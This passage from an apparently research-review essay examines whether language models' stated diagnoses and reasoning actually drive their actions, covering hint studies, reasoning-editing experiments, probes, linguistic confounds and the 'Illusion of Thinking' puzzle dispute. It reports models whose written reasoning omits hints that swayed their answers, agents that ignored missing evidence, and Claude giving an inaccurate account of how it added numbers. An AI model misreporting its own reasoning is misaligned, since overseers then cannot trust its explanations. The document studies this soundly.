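The detection rates also don't account for false alarms. A model that named all six problems every week would detect every stress period without delay. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro named problems fastest and spent the most, which could mean that they overreacted to real problems or often reacted to imaginary ones. Counting the problems they named in calm weeks would help to distinguish these explanations. A single mention is also enough for a whole period to count as detected. The models named at least one real problem in 69–80% of stressed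 weeks, compared with the 84–88% of stress periods they detected.

### When a correct diagnosis settles the action

A correct diagnosis may not be enough to choose an action. When a port is congested, the right amount to order depends on how long the congestion will last, how much stock is already at sea and what customers will want. A model that identifies the congestion but orders the wrong amount may have misjudged any of these.

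Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, give a way to check whether correct answers to a set of factual questions are enough to choose the right action. The check compares all the situations that share the same goal and the same correct answers. If at least one action is right in all of them, a model that answers correctly has enough information to choose, and a researcher can attribute a wrong action to the decision. If no action is right in all of them, even perfect answers don't determine what the model should do. For example, a question about whether the port is congested would fail this check if an importer with no stock at sea should order and one with 104 units at sea should wait.

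Li and colleagues gave 18 systems 19,663 situations from simulated households, customer service and other settings. They asked each system for the next action and, separately, for facts about the situation. Seventeen of the systems picked from a list without writing out reasoning, and the other was the reasoning model GPT-6.1. Among the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of wrong actions occurred in situations where the system answered every factual question correctly.

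This figure overstates the gap, because these systems answered every factual question correctly in most situations. GPT-6.1 did so in 94.3% of situations, and 85.2% of its wrong actions occurred in those situations. If misreading had nothing to do with wrong actions, that share would have been about 94%. GPT-6.1 chose wrongly in 30% of the situations it had misread and in 10.5% of the others. Some of the actions marked wrong were also good moves that the answer key had left out. In three simulators, 34%, 64% and 96% of the actions marked wrong after a correct reading were just as good as the official one.

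Li and colleagues then generated 1,200 situations that pass their check. Each comes with a list of four rules and the instruction to apply the first one whose condition holds. The conditions depend on four facts that the model can find in a record of earlier events. JEV, a fast commercial model, answered questions about these facts almost perfectly and always chose correctly when given only a list of facts, but it chose correctly only 79.1% of the time when given the full record. In most of its mistakes, it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one, or acted on a true fact that no rule mentioned.

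When Li and colleagues added JEV's earlier answers to the record, JEV's score rose to 96.8%. A short program that applied the rules to those answers scored 99.6%. This is good evidence of a knowing-doing gap, because JEV's answers were enough to determine the right action. GPT-6.1 scored 92.8% from the full record, but most of its mistakes were misreadings, and adding its own answers hardly helped.

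Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used a similar method in simple two-player games. They estimated three open models' predictions of the opponent's actions, calculated the best response to those predictions, and found that this response would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

But some of those games may not have required the model to predict its opponent's choice. In the example that Sobotka and colleagues print, action B scores 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on the opponent, and action A scores 4.2 or 4.4. B is better whatever the opponent does, but the history shows the model choosing A in two of three rounds. If all four payoffs are independent random numbers, one action will be better regardless of the opponent's choice in half of all games. Choosing the worse action in such a game is a poor decision, but not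 a failure to act on a belief about the opponent. The models also had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, and they tended to favour particular letters.

### Acting because of a reason

Even when a model diagnoses correctly and acts well, the diagnosis may not have affected the action. Philosophers call the connection in question *basing*. To know something, a person must believe it because of good evidence, not just have both the evidence and the belief. Chacón Sartori gives the example of a student who answers correctly but ignored the teacher's explanation. He uses the term to mean that a model's action is based on its explanation if the model acts because of that explanation.

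Chacón Sartori connects this with *epistemic luck*, where someone is right by accident, such as a person who happens to read the correct time from a stopped clock. He argues that the compiler experiment was similar, because vectorisation helped for reasons unrelated to the model's explanation. However, if a model's hints often work because it has learned good rules of thumb, then at most the match between its success and its explanation is accidental, not the success itself.

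He proposes that a system understands what it is doing only if its reasoning is coherent, its explanations are grounded, and its actions are based on those explanations. He calls these three conditions integrated justification, and he sorts cases by which ones they meet.

| Case | Coherent | Grounded | Based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine understanding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compiler hints: the action works but the explanation is wrong | Yes | No | No |
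| Network tuning: the diagnosis is right but the action fails | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tacit expertise: an expert acts well but cannot explain why | No | No | Yes |
| Random or rote success | No | No | No |

The row on tacit expertise fits the definition only loosely, because a master carpenter may act on experience but can't act on an explanation she is unable to give.

More seriously, the table leaves out a case in which the reasoning is coherent but the explanation is false, and the model acts on that explanation. The compiler experiment could well be such a case, if the model chose vectorisation because of its mistaken theory about the cache.

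The mismatch between Chacón Sartori's success rates, such as 90% for hypotheses and 60% for actions in the tuning task, can't establish his conclusion that the model doesn't base its actions on its hypotheses. An action based on a correct diagnosis can still fail, as when a doctor correctly diagnoses an infection but prescribes an antibiotic that doesn't work. Gradient clipping is a textbook remedy for the spiking gradients the model had identified, so the model may well have chosen it because of that diagnosis.

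Equal success rates wouldn't show that a model bases its actions on its diagnoses, either. It could have learned from the same textbooks to state the correct diagnosis and to apply the usual remedy, without using the diagnosis to choose the remedy. Its diagnoses and actions might then both be right 90% of the time, even though it would have acted the same way without the diagnosis.

To test what an action is based on, a researcher has to change something and see whether the action changes too. Zhang and Li's work on biology agents provides some results of this kind. Many of the agents noticed that the evidence was missing and gave the expected answer anyway, so their answers evidently didn't depend on the evidence.

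### Tests in which the cause of a choice is known

Researchers can plant a cause by adding a hint that suggests an answer. They ask each question with and without the hint to see when the hint changes the model's answer, then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models this way in May 2025.

*Lie to Me* (2026) applied the method to 12 open models. In 10,276 cases where a hint had influenced the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These figures depend on the grading method. When another method replaced Claude Sonnet's judgements, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think's rate fell from 81.0% to 71.9%, while DeepSeek's rose to 97.6%.

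A researcher can also train the cause into the model, as Plunkett and colleagues did in 2025. Suppose she trains a model to choose between flats by a fixed rule that weights rent at 0.2, floor area at 0.7 and distance from the station at 0.1. The training examples show only the choices. She uses new choices to check that the model has learned the weights, then asks it how much each factor matters to it. If she picked the weights at random, common sense about what tenants want won't help the model answer, so an accurate report would meet Nisbett and Wilson's standard of beating an outsider's guess. But the test covers a model's general account of its preferences, not the reason it writes before a particular action.

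The most direct way to test whether an action is based on a stated reason is to edit the reason and see whether the action changes. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model, in a maze drawn in text. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it reasoned in writing before every move. The researchers could stop the reasoning at any point and force the model to choose a move.

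In one experiment, the model received a maze position together with reasoning it had written for a different position. On average, it gave the move that went with this reasoning a probability of 60–67%, and its original move for the current position only 13–17%. Another experiment added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched if its eventual move had a probability below 70%, and still switched 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

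The written reasoning clearly can influence the action. But a sentence that names the correct move states a conclusion without giving a reason for it. Because the choice was forced, the model also had no chance to detect a problem and correct itself.

Okcu and colleagues also found that the model usually settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning. In all but about one of the 753 decisions where the text announced a choice, the model's preference had already settled, typically 523 tokens before the announcement (a token is a word or part of a word). What the model wrote after settling did not change its choice, though an inserted sentence might have.

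A stricter test would change only the model's stated reason. Suppose a tuning run is unstable, and the measurements fit two causes equally well: a learning rate that is too high, or a few very large gradients. The model names the gradients as the cause and turns on gradient clipping. The researcher returns to the point just before the action, changes the stated cause to the learning rate, and lets the model continue. If the model acts on its stated reason, it should now lower the learning rate. As a control, she rewords the original reason without changing its meaning, which should have no effect on the action.

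The two causes have to fit the evidence equally well, because a sensible model might otherwise reject the altered reason. The edited texts should also be about the same length. Wang (2026) points out in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that extra text gives a model more steps of computation, which can affect the answer whatever the text contains. A change in the action to match the edited reason is strong evidence that the model acts on what it writes. An unchanged action is weaker evidence against this, because the original reason and a habit might each have been enough to produce it.

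### What internal states add

A model's stated beliefs may differ from the information inside it. Researchers can study this information with a *probe*, a simple program trained to read a fact from the model's internal numbers. Sobotka and colleagues compared probes' readings with the models' answers to direct questions about hidden features of a game, such as an opponent's card. The probes were more accurate in four of five comparisons. A model that gives a wrong diagnosis may therefore still contain the information needed for a better one.

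But a model's decision may not depend on a fact that a probe can read. Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, studied small models that work through intermediate steps in internal numbers instead of text. Earlier researchers had found patterns in these numbers that looked like a search through several possible answers. Aswal and colleagues found much the same patterns in control models that lacked the mechanism supposed to produce them. Removing the internal steps from one model barely changed its accuracy on a puzzle about connected points (98.0% to 97.8%) but reduced its accuracy in arithmetic from 35.7% to 7.7%. The steps evidently mattered for the arithmetic but not for the puzzle, which the patterns alone could not have shown.

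Editing internal states has had mixed results. When Sobotka and colleagues altered the models' internal estimate of an opponent's strategy, the models' play shifted towards moves that suited the new estimate in around 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. The same kind of edit had almost no effect on gpt-oss-20b in a version of poker. Okcu and colleagues tried to steer the model towards a particular move in the maze and succeeded in 3.6% of cases, no more often than with a random edit of the same size. Replacing the whole internal state for the last 12 tokens worked in 20.8% of cases. They note that the model may still use the information somewhere the edits missed.

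They also used probes to measure the gap between belief and action before and after the model reasoned. The gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, although the probe became less accurate at reading the model's position. The comparison is shaky because it depends on an estimate of how much the model values each position, which the researchers inferred from its moves. Before reasoning, this estimate predicted 29.2% of new moves correctly, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Part of the measured gap may be error in the estimate.

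Wang argues that researchers should treat internal states, not the written text, as the default place to study reasoning. He says it would count against this view if edits to the text influenced answers more than comparable edits to internal states, and if the model's choice followed the text instead of coming before it. The maze experiments support him on timing, since the model settled on a move before stating it. They count against him on influence, since edits to the text had much more effect. However, the text edits replaced everything the model had written with borrowed reasoning, while the internal edits covered at most 12 tokens, so the two were not comparable.

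## Removing confounds from language and from human comparison

One of the biology questions in Zhang and Li's test refers to "the rod opsin gene", and the right answer is rods. A model can get this right without opening the data, and perhaps without knowing any biology. This is a linguistic confound, where the language of a task lets a model succeed, or seem to succeed, without using the evidence. An anthropomorphic confound arises when a researcher interprets a human-sounding explanation as proof of human-like understanding, or a failure to reason like a person as proof that the model lacks the ability.

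The simplest linguistic confound is wording that contains the answer. A question can also match text that the model has memorised. Six of Zhang and Li's questions are about which gene marks a certain type of cell, which is textbook material, and the Claude models answered 96% of them correctly with no data. Vague language can also make it unclear whether an explanation is correct. If a model's explanation is that a drug "acts on the immune system", a generous grader might accept it for many different mechanisms.

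### What a clock can settle

Chacón Sartori chose hardware and numerical tasks partly to avoid these problems. He argues that if explanations don't match causes even when the outcome is a measured running time or loss value, nobody can blame an ambiguous question or a reader who projects human qualities onto the model. He is right about the outcome, because a grader's opinion of an explanation doesn't affect how long the program takes to run.

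Chacón Sartori goes further and rates the tasks' dependence on meaning as "none". This overlooks the words the model reads, such as "cache miss rate" as the label of a measurement and "unroll" as the name of an option. He himself refers to "decades of folklore" about compilers, from which he says models learn, for example, that a high miss rate suggests a program limited by memory. A model could apply that rule because of the label and barely use the number beside it.

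A designer could replace the names with codes, such as "signal 3" and "option 17". But the model would then have to discover what each option does, and in the tuning task it had only ten rounds for 24 options. The designer would need to allow many more rounds or add a short definition of each code, which would bring back some of the language.

Language also re-enters the test when someone has to judge whether a written hypothesis matches the measurements. Many researchers give this job to another language model, and they may check its grades against a second model's. Zhang and Li's results show that agreement between the two can be weak evidence that the grades are right. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol agreed perfectly on whether answers were correct, and their overall scores had a correlation of 0.91. But both usually favoured agents that ignored reversed evidence, because both relied on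 the same outdated answer key.

### Replacing gene names with codes

Zhang and Li tested the effect of names on ten of their biology questions. They replaced each gene's name with a single code, such as G21386, in the data, question, answer options and background text. They also deleted columns that an agent could have used to look up the names. When they repeated their checks on the edited data, they got the same results.

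The table combines the results for the three Claude models, each run three times on each version. The last row gives evidence-grounded accuracy, which counts a correct answer only if the agent also responds properly when the evidence disappears or reverses.

| | Real gene names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
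| Credit for the official answer after its evidence was deleted | 79% | 52% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

The models did little better than guessing among four options without data but almost as well as before with it, so they could do the analysis when they had to. The two GPT models changed in the same way. GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs with codes and 53% with names.

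The codes did not remove all prior knowledge. On one question, the models recognised the study from its background text and remembered its finding, so they answered correctly 80% of the time even without data. The codes also did not stop agents from answering by elimination. When Zhang and Li deleted the gene the question was about, agents often checked the other three options, found that none fitted, and chose the missing one.

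The rise from 58% to 93% is strong evidence that gene names affect how agents use data, but it does not show that the names were misleading them, since an agent that recognises the genes may reasonably suspect a labelling error in an edited file. Names also help biologists clean data. Human mitochondrial genes have names beginning with "MT-", and unusually high activity in these genes often indicates a damaged cell. Renaming the genes prevents agents from using this legitimate knowledge as well as memorised answers.

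Another of Zhang and Li's results fits less well with the idea that memorised answers override the data. Agents followed reversed evidence in 62% of runs where they had known the answer without data, and in 57% of the other runs. If prior knowledge were the main obstacle, the first figure should be lower than the second. Zhang and Li regard the renaming experiment as the more direct test, reasonably, because the questions in this comparison also differ in other ways.

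Researchers could separate bias from justified doubt by keeping the real names but telling the agent that the data are simulated and that genes may behave differently from real ones. Suspicion of a labelling error would then no longer justify giving the textbook answer.

### Tasks with altered rules

Instead of taking prior knowledge away by renaming, researchers can change a task's rules so that the memorised answer is wrong. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) made this approach well known with *Reasoning or Reciting?*, which tested models on familiar tasks under unfamiliar assumptions. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, where each place is worth nine times the place to its right. Other tasks changed the starting positions of chess pieces, or numbered list items from one in a programming language that counts from zero. The models retained some ability under the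 new rules but did consistently worse than under the usual ones. Wu and colleagues also asked simple questions about each new rule to check that the models had understood it.

The more recent *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) contains 149 altered versions of well-known logic puzzles. Three people graded the answers. OpenAI's o3 solved 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, solved 29.5%. o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o got wrong, and GPT-4o solved three that o3 got wrong. Reasoning at length may have helped o3 notice the changes, but the two models differ in other ways, and newer models may do much better. NewtonBench, which alters physical laws, is a harder test of this kind because the model has to discover the new law by experiment.

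Low scores on altered tasks can be hard to interpret. Suppose ABC becomes ABE, and a model must change MNO in the same way. The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse on such problems when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the models understood the analogy but miscounted, because the scrambled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which the models did poorly unless they could run code.

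### Holding models to human standards

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use this dispute to illustrate a wider problem. Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does on a task, from competence, the underlying capacity. A student might perform well without being competent by cheating, or perform badly despite being competent because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily suspect models of performing well without competence but rarely consider that a model may be competent and still perform badly.

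They call this bias *auxiliary oversight*: assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the capacity being tested. The failure may instead come from an *auxiliary factor*, something that affects performance but isn't part of that capacity. They describe three kinds:

- **Extra demands of the test.** A model may do badly when asked whether "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied", yet still give the grammatical sentence a higher probability.
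- **Too little computation.** One experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars "because the ___ were too big". With few internal steps it preferred "jars", and with more it preferred "glow sticks".
- **Interference.** Small models trained on clock arithmetic sometimes learned a general method but still made mistakes, because answers they had memorised earlier got in the way.

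Unequal conditions can also distort comparisons with people. In one study of complicated nested sentences, people did better than models, but only the people had received instructions and training. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe is *mechanistic chauvinism*, which means denying that a model is really competent whenever its method differs from the human one. They argue that competence depends on whether the method is general. A model that has memorised a huge table of sums can't add, but one with a general method can, even if no person adds that way.

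An example from Anthropic's work tracing Claude's internal computation shows why both kinds of mistake about models are tempting. When Claude added 36 and 59, one part of the computation estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. This unusual method worked, but when asked how it had got the answer, Claude gave a human-sounding and inaccurate explanation. It said it had added the ones and carried the 1, as children learn to do at school.

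Auxiliary factors are useful, but researchers can use them to excuse any failure if they propose them only afterwards. A designer should name the likely factors in advance and test each one separately. With the scrambled alphabet, she could ask the model which letter comes two places after C. If it can't answer, its failure on the analogies is little evidence about its ability to solve analogies. If it answers correctly and still fails the analogies, trouble with counting is unlikely to be the reason.

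### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A dispute that began in June 2025 shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as auxiliary. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made larger step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the solution takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. The models had to write out every move without tools, and a simulator checked the list.

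Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that point the models wrote less reasoning, although most were well below their output limits. Giving them the solution procedure for two of the puzzles did not help. Shojaee and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple, concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the test results reflected limits on output rather than limits on reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write at most 64,000 tokens, so at about ten tokens per move, a solution for more than 12 or 13 disks would not fit. But the models were already failing at around eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen first put the limit at six or seven disks because he assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again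 at every step. He corrected the calculation after commenters pointed out that models don't do this.

He now suggests that the models chose to stop early, and cites an output in which one did so "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures. But Shojaee and colleagues report that the first error in eight-disk solutions came at around the 40th move, and stopping early does not explain a wrong move. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also judged 30,000 tokens enough for puzzles of up to eight disks.

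Lawsen was right to object to another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, so the models scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped these cases. They point out that models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, and that the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

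He also found a confusing instruction in a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. The models were told to find the shortest solution, which can be very hard to compute, but the simulator accepted any valid one. A model that followed the instruction closely was attempting a harder task than the one it was scored on.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, add that small errors accumulate. A model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time will finish the 8,191 moves for 13 disks only 44% of the time (0.9999⁸¹⁹¹ ≈ 0.44). This is a sensible baseline, but a constant error rate doesn't fit the results for smaller puzzles. If errors were equally likely at every move and the first error typically came at move 40, a model would complete the 31 moves for five disks only about half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost perfectly, so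 its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew.

The ban on tools is harder to judge. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. Khan and colleagues let o4-mini run code on a River Crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. After its first plan failed in its own simulation, it found one that worked. Without tools, the same model had sometimes answered that much smaller, solvable puzzles were "logically impossible".

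Shojaee and colleagues reply that a maths teacher who sets an integral wants to see the student's reasoning, not a calculator's output, and that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. This is a fair objection to Lawsen's test, since a model could write the Tower of Hanoi program from memory. But writing out 255 moves isn't a good test of understanding either, because someone can understand the method and still lose their place. Carrying out the moves is an auxiliary demand if the test is meant to measure knowledge of how the puzzle works, but if it is meant to measure how reliably a model follows a long procedure, a tool would do the work being tested.

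Shojaee and colleagues did not test people on the same puzzles. Even a critic of language models concedes in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) that many people make mistakes with eight disks. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* argues more broadly that the study overlooked mundane explanations for the models' failures.

Khan and colleagues sometimes make the opposite mistake. They compare o4-mini's false claims of impossibility to "learned helplessness", in which animals or people stop trying after repeated failure. They also compare its change of plan to a response to "cognitive dissonance". Their evidence is a few transcripts, which show that the model revised a failed plan but not that anything like these human states was involved.

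### How later models do on the puzzles

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and other models on Checkers Jumping, another of the original puzzles. The player starts with a row of n red pieces, a gap and n blue pieces, and has to swap the two colours by sliding and jumping. The earlier models were failing by n = 4, which takes 24 moves. Pushkin and Abbé banned tools but told the models the winning strategy, and asked for one move at a time.

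GPT-5.2 solved at most 36% of puzzles at each size from n = 13 to n = 17. It almost never got most steps wrong, but at n = 15 it got a few wrong more than half the time. Asking several times and taking the most common answer didn't reliably help, because the model kept making the same mistake. The difficult steps also differed between models, so the puzzle alone doesn't fully explain why those steps were difficult.

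To solve this, Pushkin and Abbé asked the model for a single move several times and accepted it if all the answers agreed. If they didn't, the model planned eight moves ahead, from both the current position and the previous one, until one move had a clear lead in the votes. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle from n = 13 to n = 16, and 80% at n = 17, which takes 323 moves. It could therefore follow a known strategy much further than the original results might suggest, but only with a lot of outside support. The experiment doesn't show whether it could have found the strategy.

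Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, are more pessimistic. They tested six models on nine puzzles and found that stronger models got further but still failed on harder levels. On the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided collapse, while GPT-5 Pro did best on logic problems. However, Utsho and colleagues count failure to finish within the token budget as collapse, and they did not raise the budget for harder levels, so output limits may again look like reasoning failures. Checking answers with a program prevents a good explanation from influencing the result, but the program can still apply the wrong rule. Their published checking procedure for Checkers Jumping accepts jumps over a piece of the same colour, which the rules forbid.

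Both studies predate the GPT-6 models, so current models may do better. With tools, River Crossing was already within reach of o4-mini in 2025.

### Whether people unite knowing and doing

Chacón Sartori writes that language models separate knowing why something works from being able to do it, two things that "human cognition typically integrates". He gives no measurements of people for comparison, but Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent made some in the 1980s, using tasks whose causes they knew exactly.

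In *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (1984), they asked people to manage a simulated sugar factory. On each turn the participant chose the size of the workforce, with the aim of keeping output at 9,000 tons. The output followed this equation:

Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁ + e

Here Pₜ is the new output in thousands of tons, Wₜ is the new workforce in hundreds, and Pₜ₋₁ is the previous output. The last term, e, is −1, 0 or 1 at random. Workforce and output both range from 1 to 12.

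The obvious strategy of hiring 900 workers and keeping them fails under this equation. Suppose the factory has just produced 6,000 tons. Leaving out the random term, hiring 900 workers raises output to 2 × 9 − 6 = 12, or 12,000 tons. If the manager keeps the same 900 workers, output falls back to 2 × 9 − 12 = 6, or 6,000 tons, and it would keep alternating between the two. A better rule is to choose a workforce about halfway between the last output and the target. After 6,000 tons, that means 700 or 800 workers, which gives 8,000 or 10,000 tons. Because of the random term, any output within 1,000 tons of the target counted as a success.

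Practice made people significantly better at controlling the factory, but no better at answering written questions about it afterwards. Telling people how to reach the target improved their answers but not their control, unless they also had to talk through their decisions as they made them. Chacón Sartori reports roughly the same two patterns for Claude Opus 4.5, whose actions were better than its explanations in one task and worse in the other. This split between action and explanation is therefore not unique to language models, although one artificial task can't show how often it occurs in everyday life.

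Later researchers questioned whether the written questions had measured what people knew. In *Insight without Awareness*, Stanley, Mathews and colleagues (1989) asked practised participants to explain to someone else how to control the system. Newcomers who received these explanations did better than those who didn't, so the practised participants could express some useful knowledge. However, their own control had improved well before their explanations became useful, so part of the original finding still holds.

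Another problem, which Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) pointed out, is that someone who controls the factory well keeps output near 9,000 tons and rarely sees what happens at other levels. If a question asks what 500 workers would produce after an output of 3,000 tons, that person may never have seen the situation, while a worse manager may have seen it several times. Better managers could therefore give worse answers even if everyone could report all they had learned.

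*Characteristics of Dissociable Human Learning Systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) sets two conditions for claims that people know more than they can say. The questions given to participants must be about the information they use in the task, and must be sensitive enough to detect it. For example, a participant who has learned what to do in a few familiar situations might fail a question about the general rule.

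Tests of language models should meet the same conditions. A model might choose good compiler hints because it has learned which hints suit which kinds of loop. Asking it about cache misses would then not test the knowledge it uses, and a wrong answer would be little evidence about whether it could explain its choices in other terms. A researcher could use Stanley and colleagues' method by giving one model's explanations to another model that hasn't seen the task. Any improvement in the second model's performance would show that the explanations contain useful knowledge. As with KEET's reports, however, useful advice can still rest on a false account of the cause.
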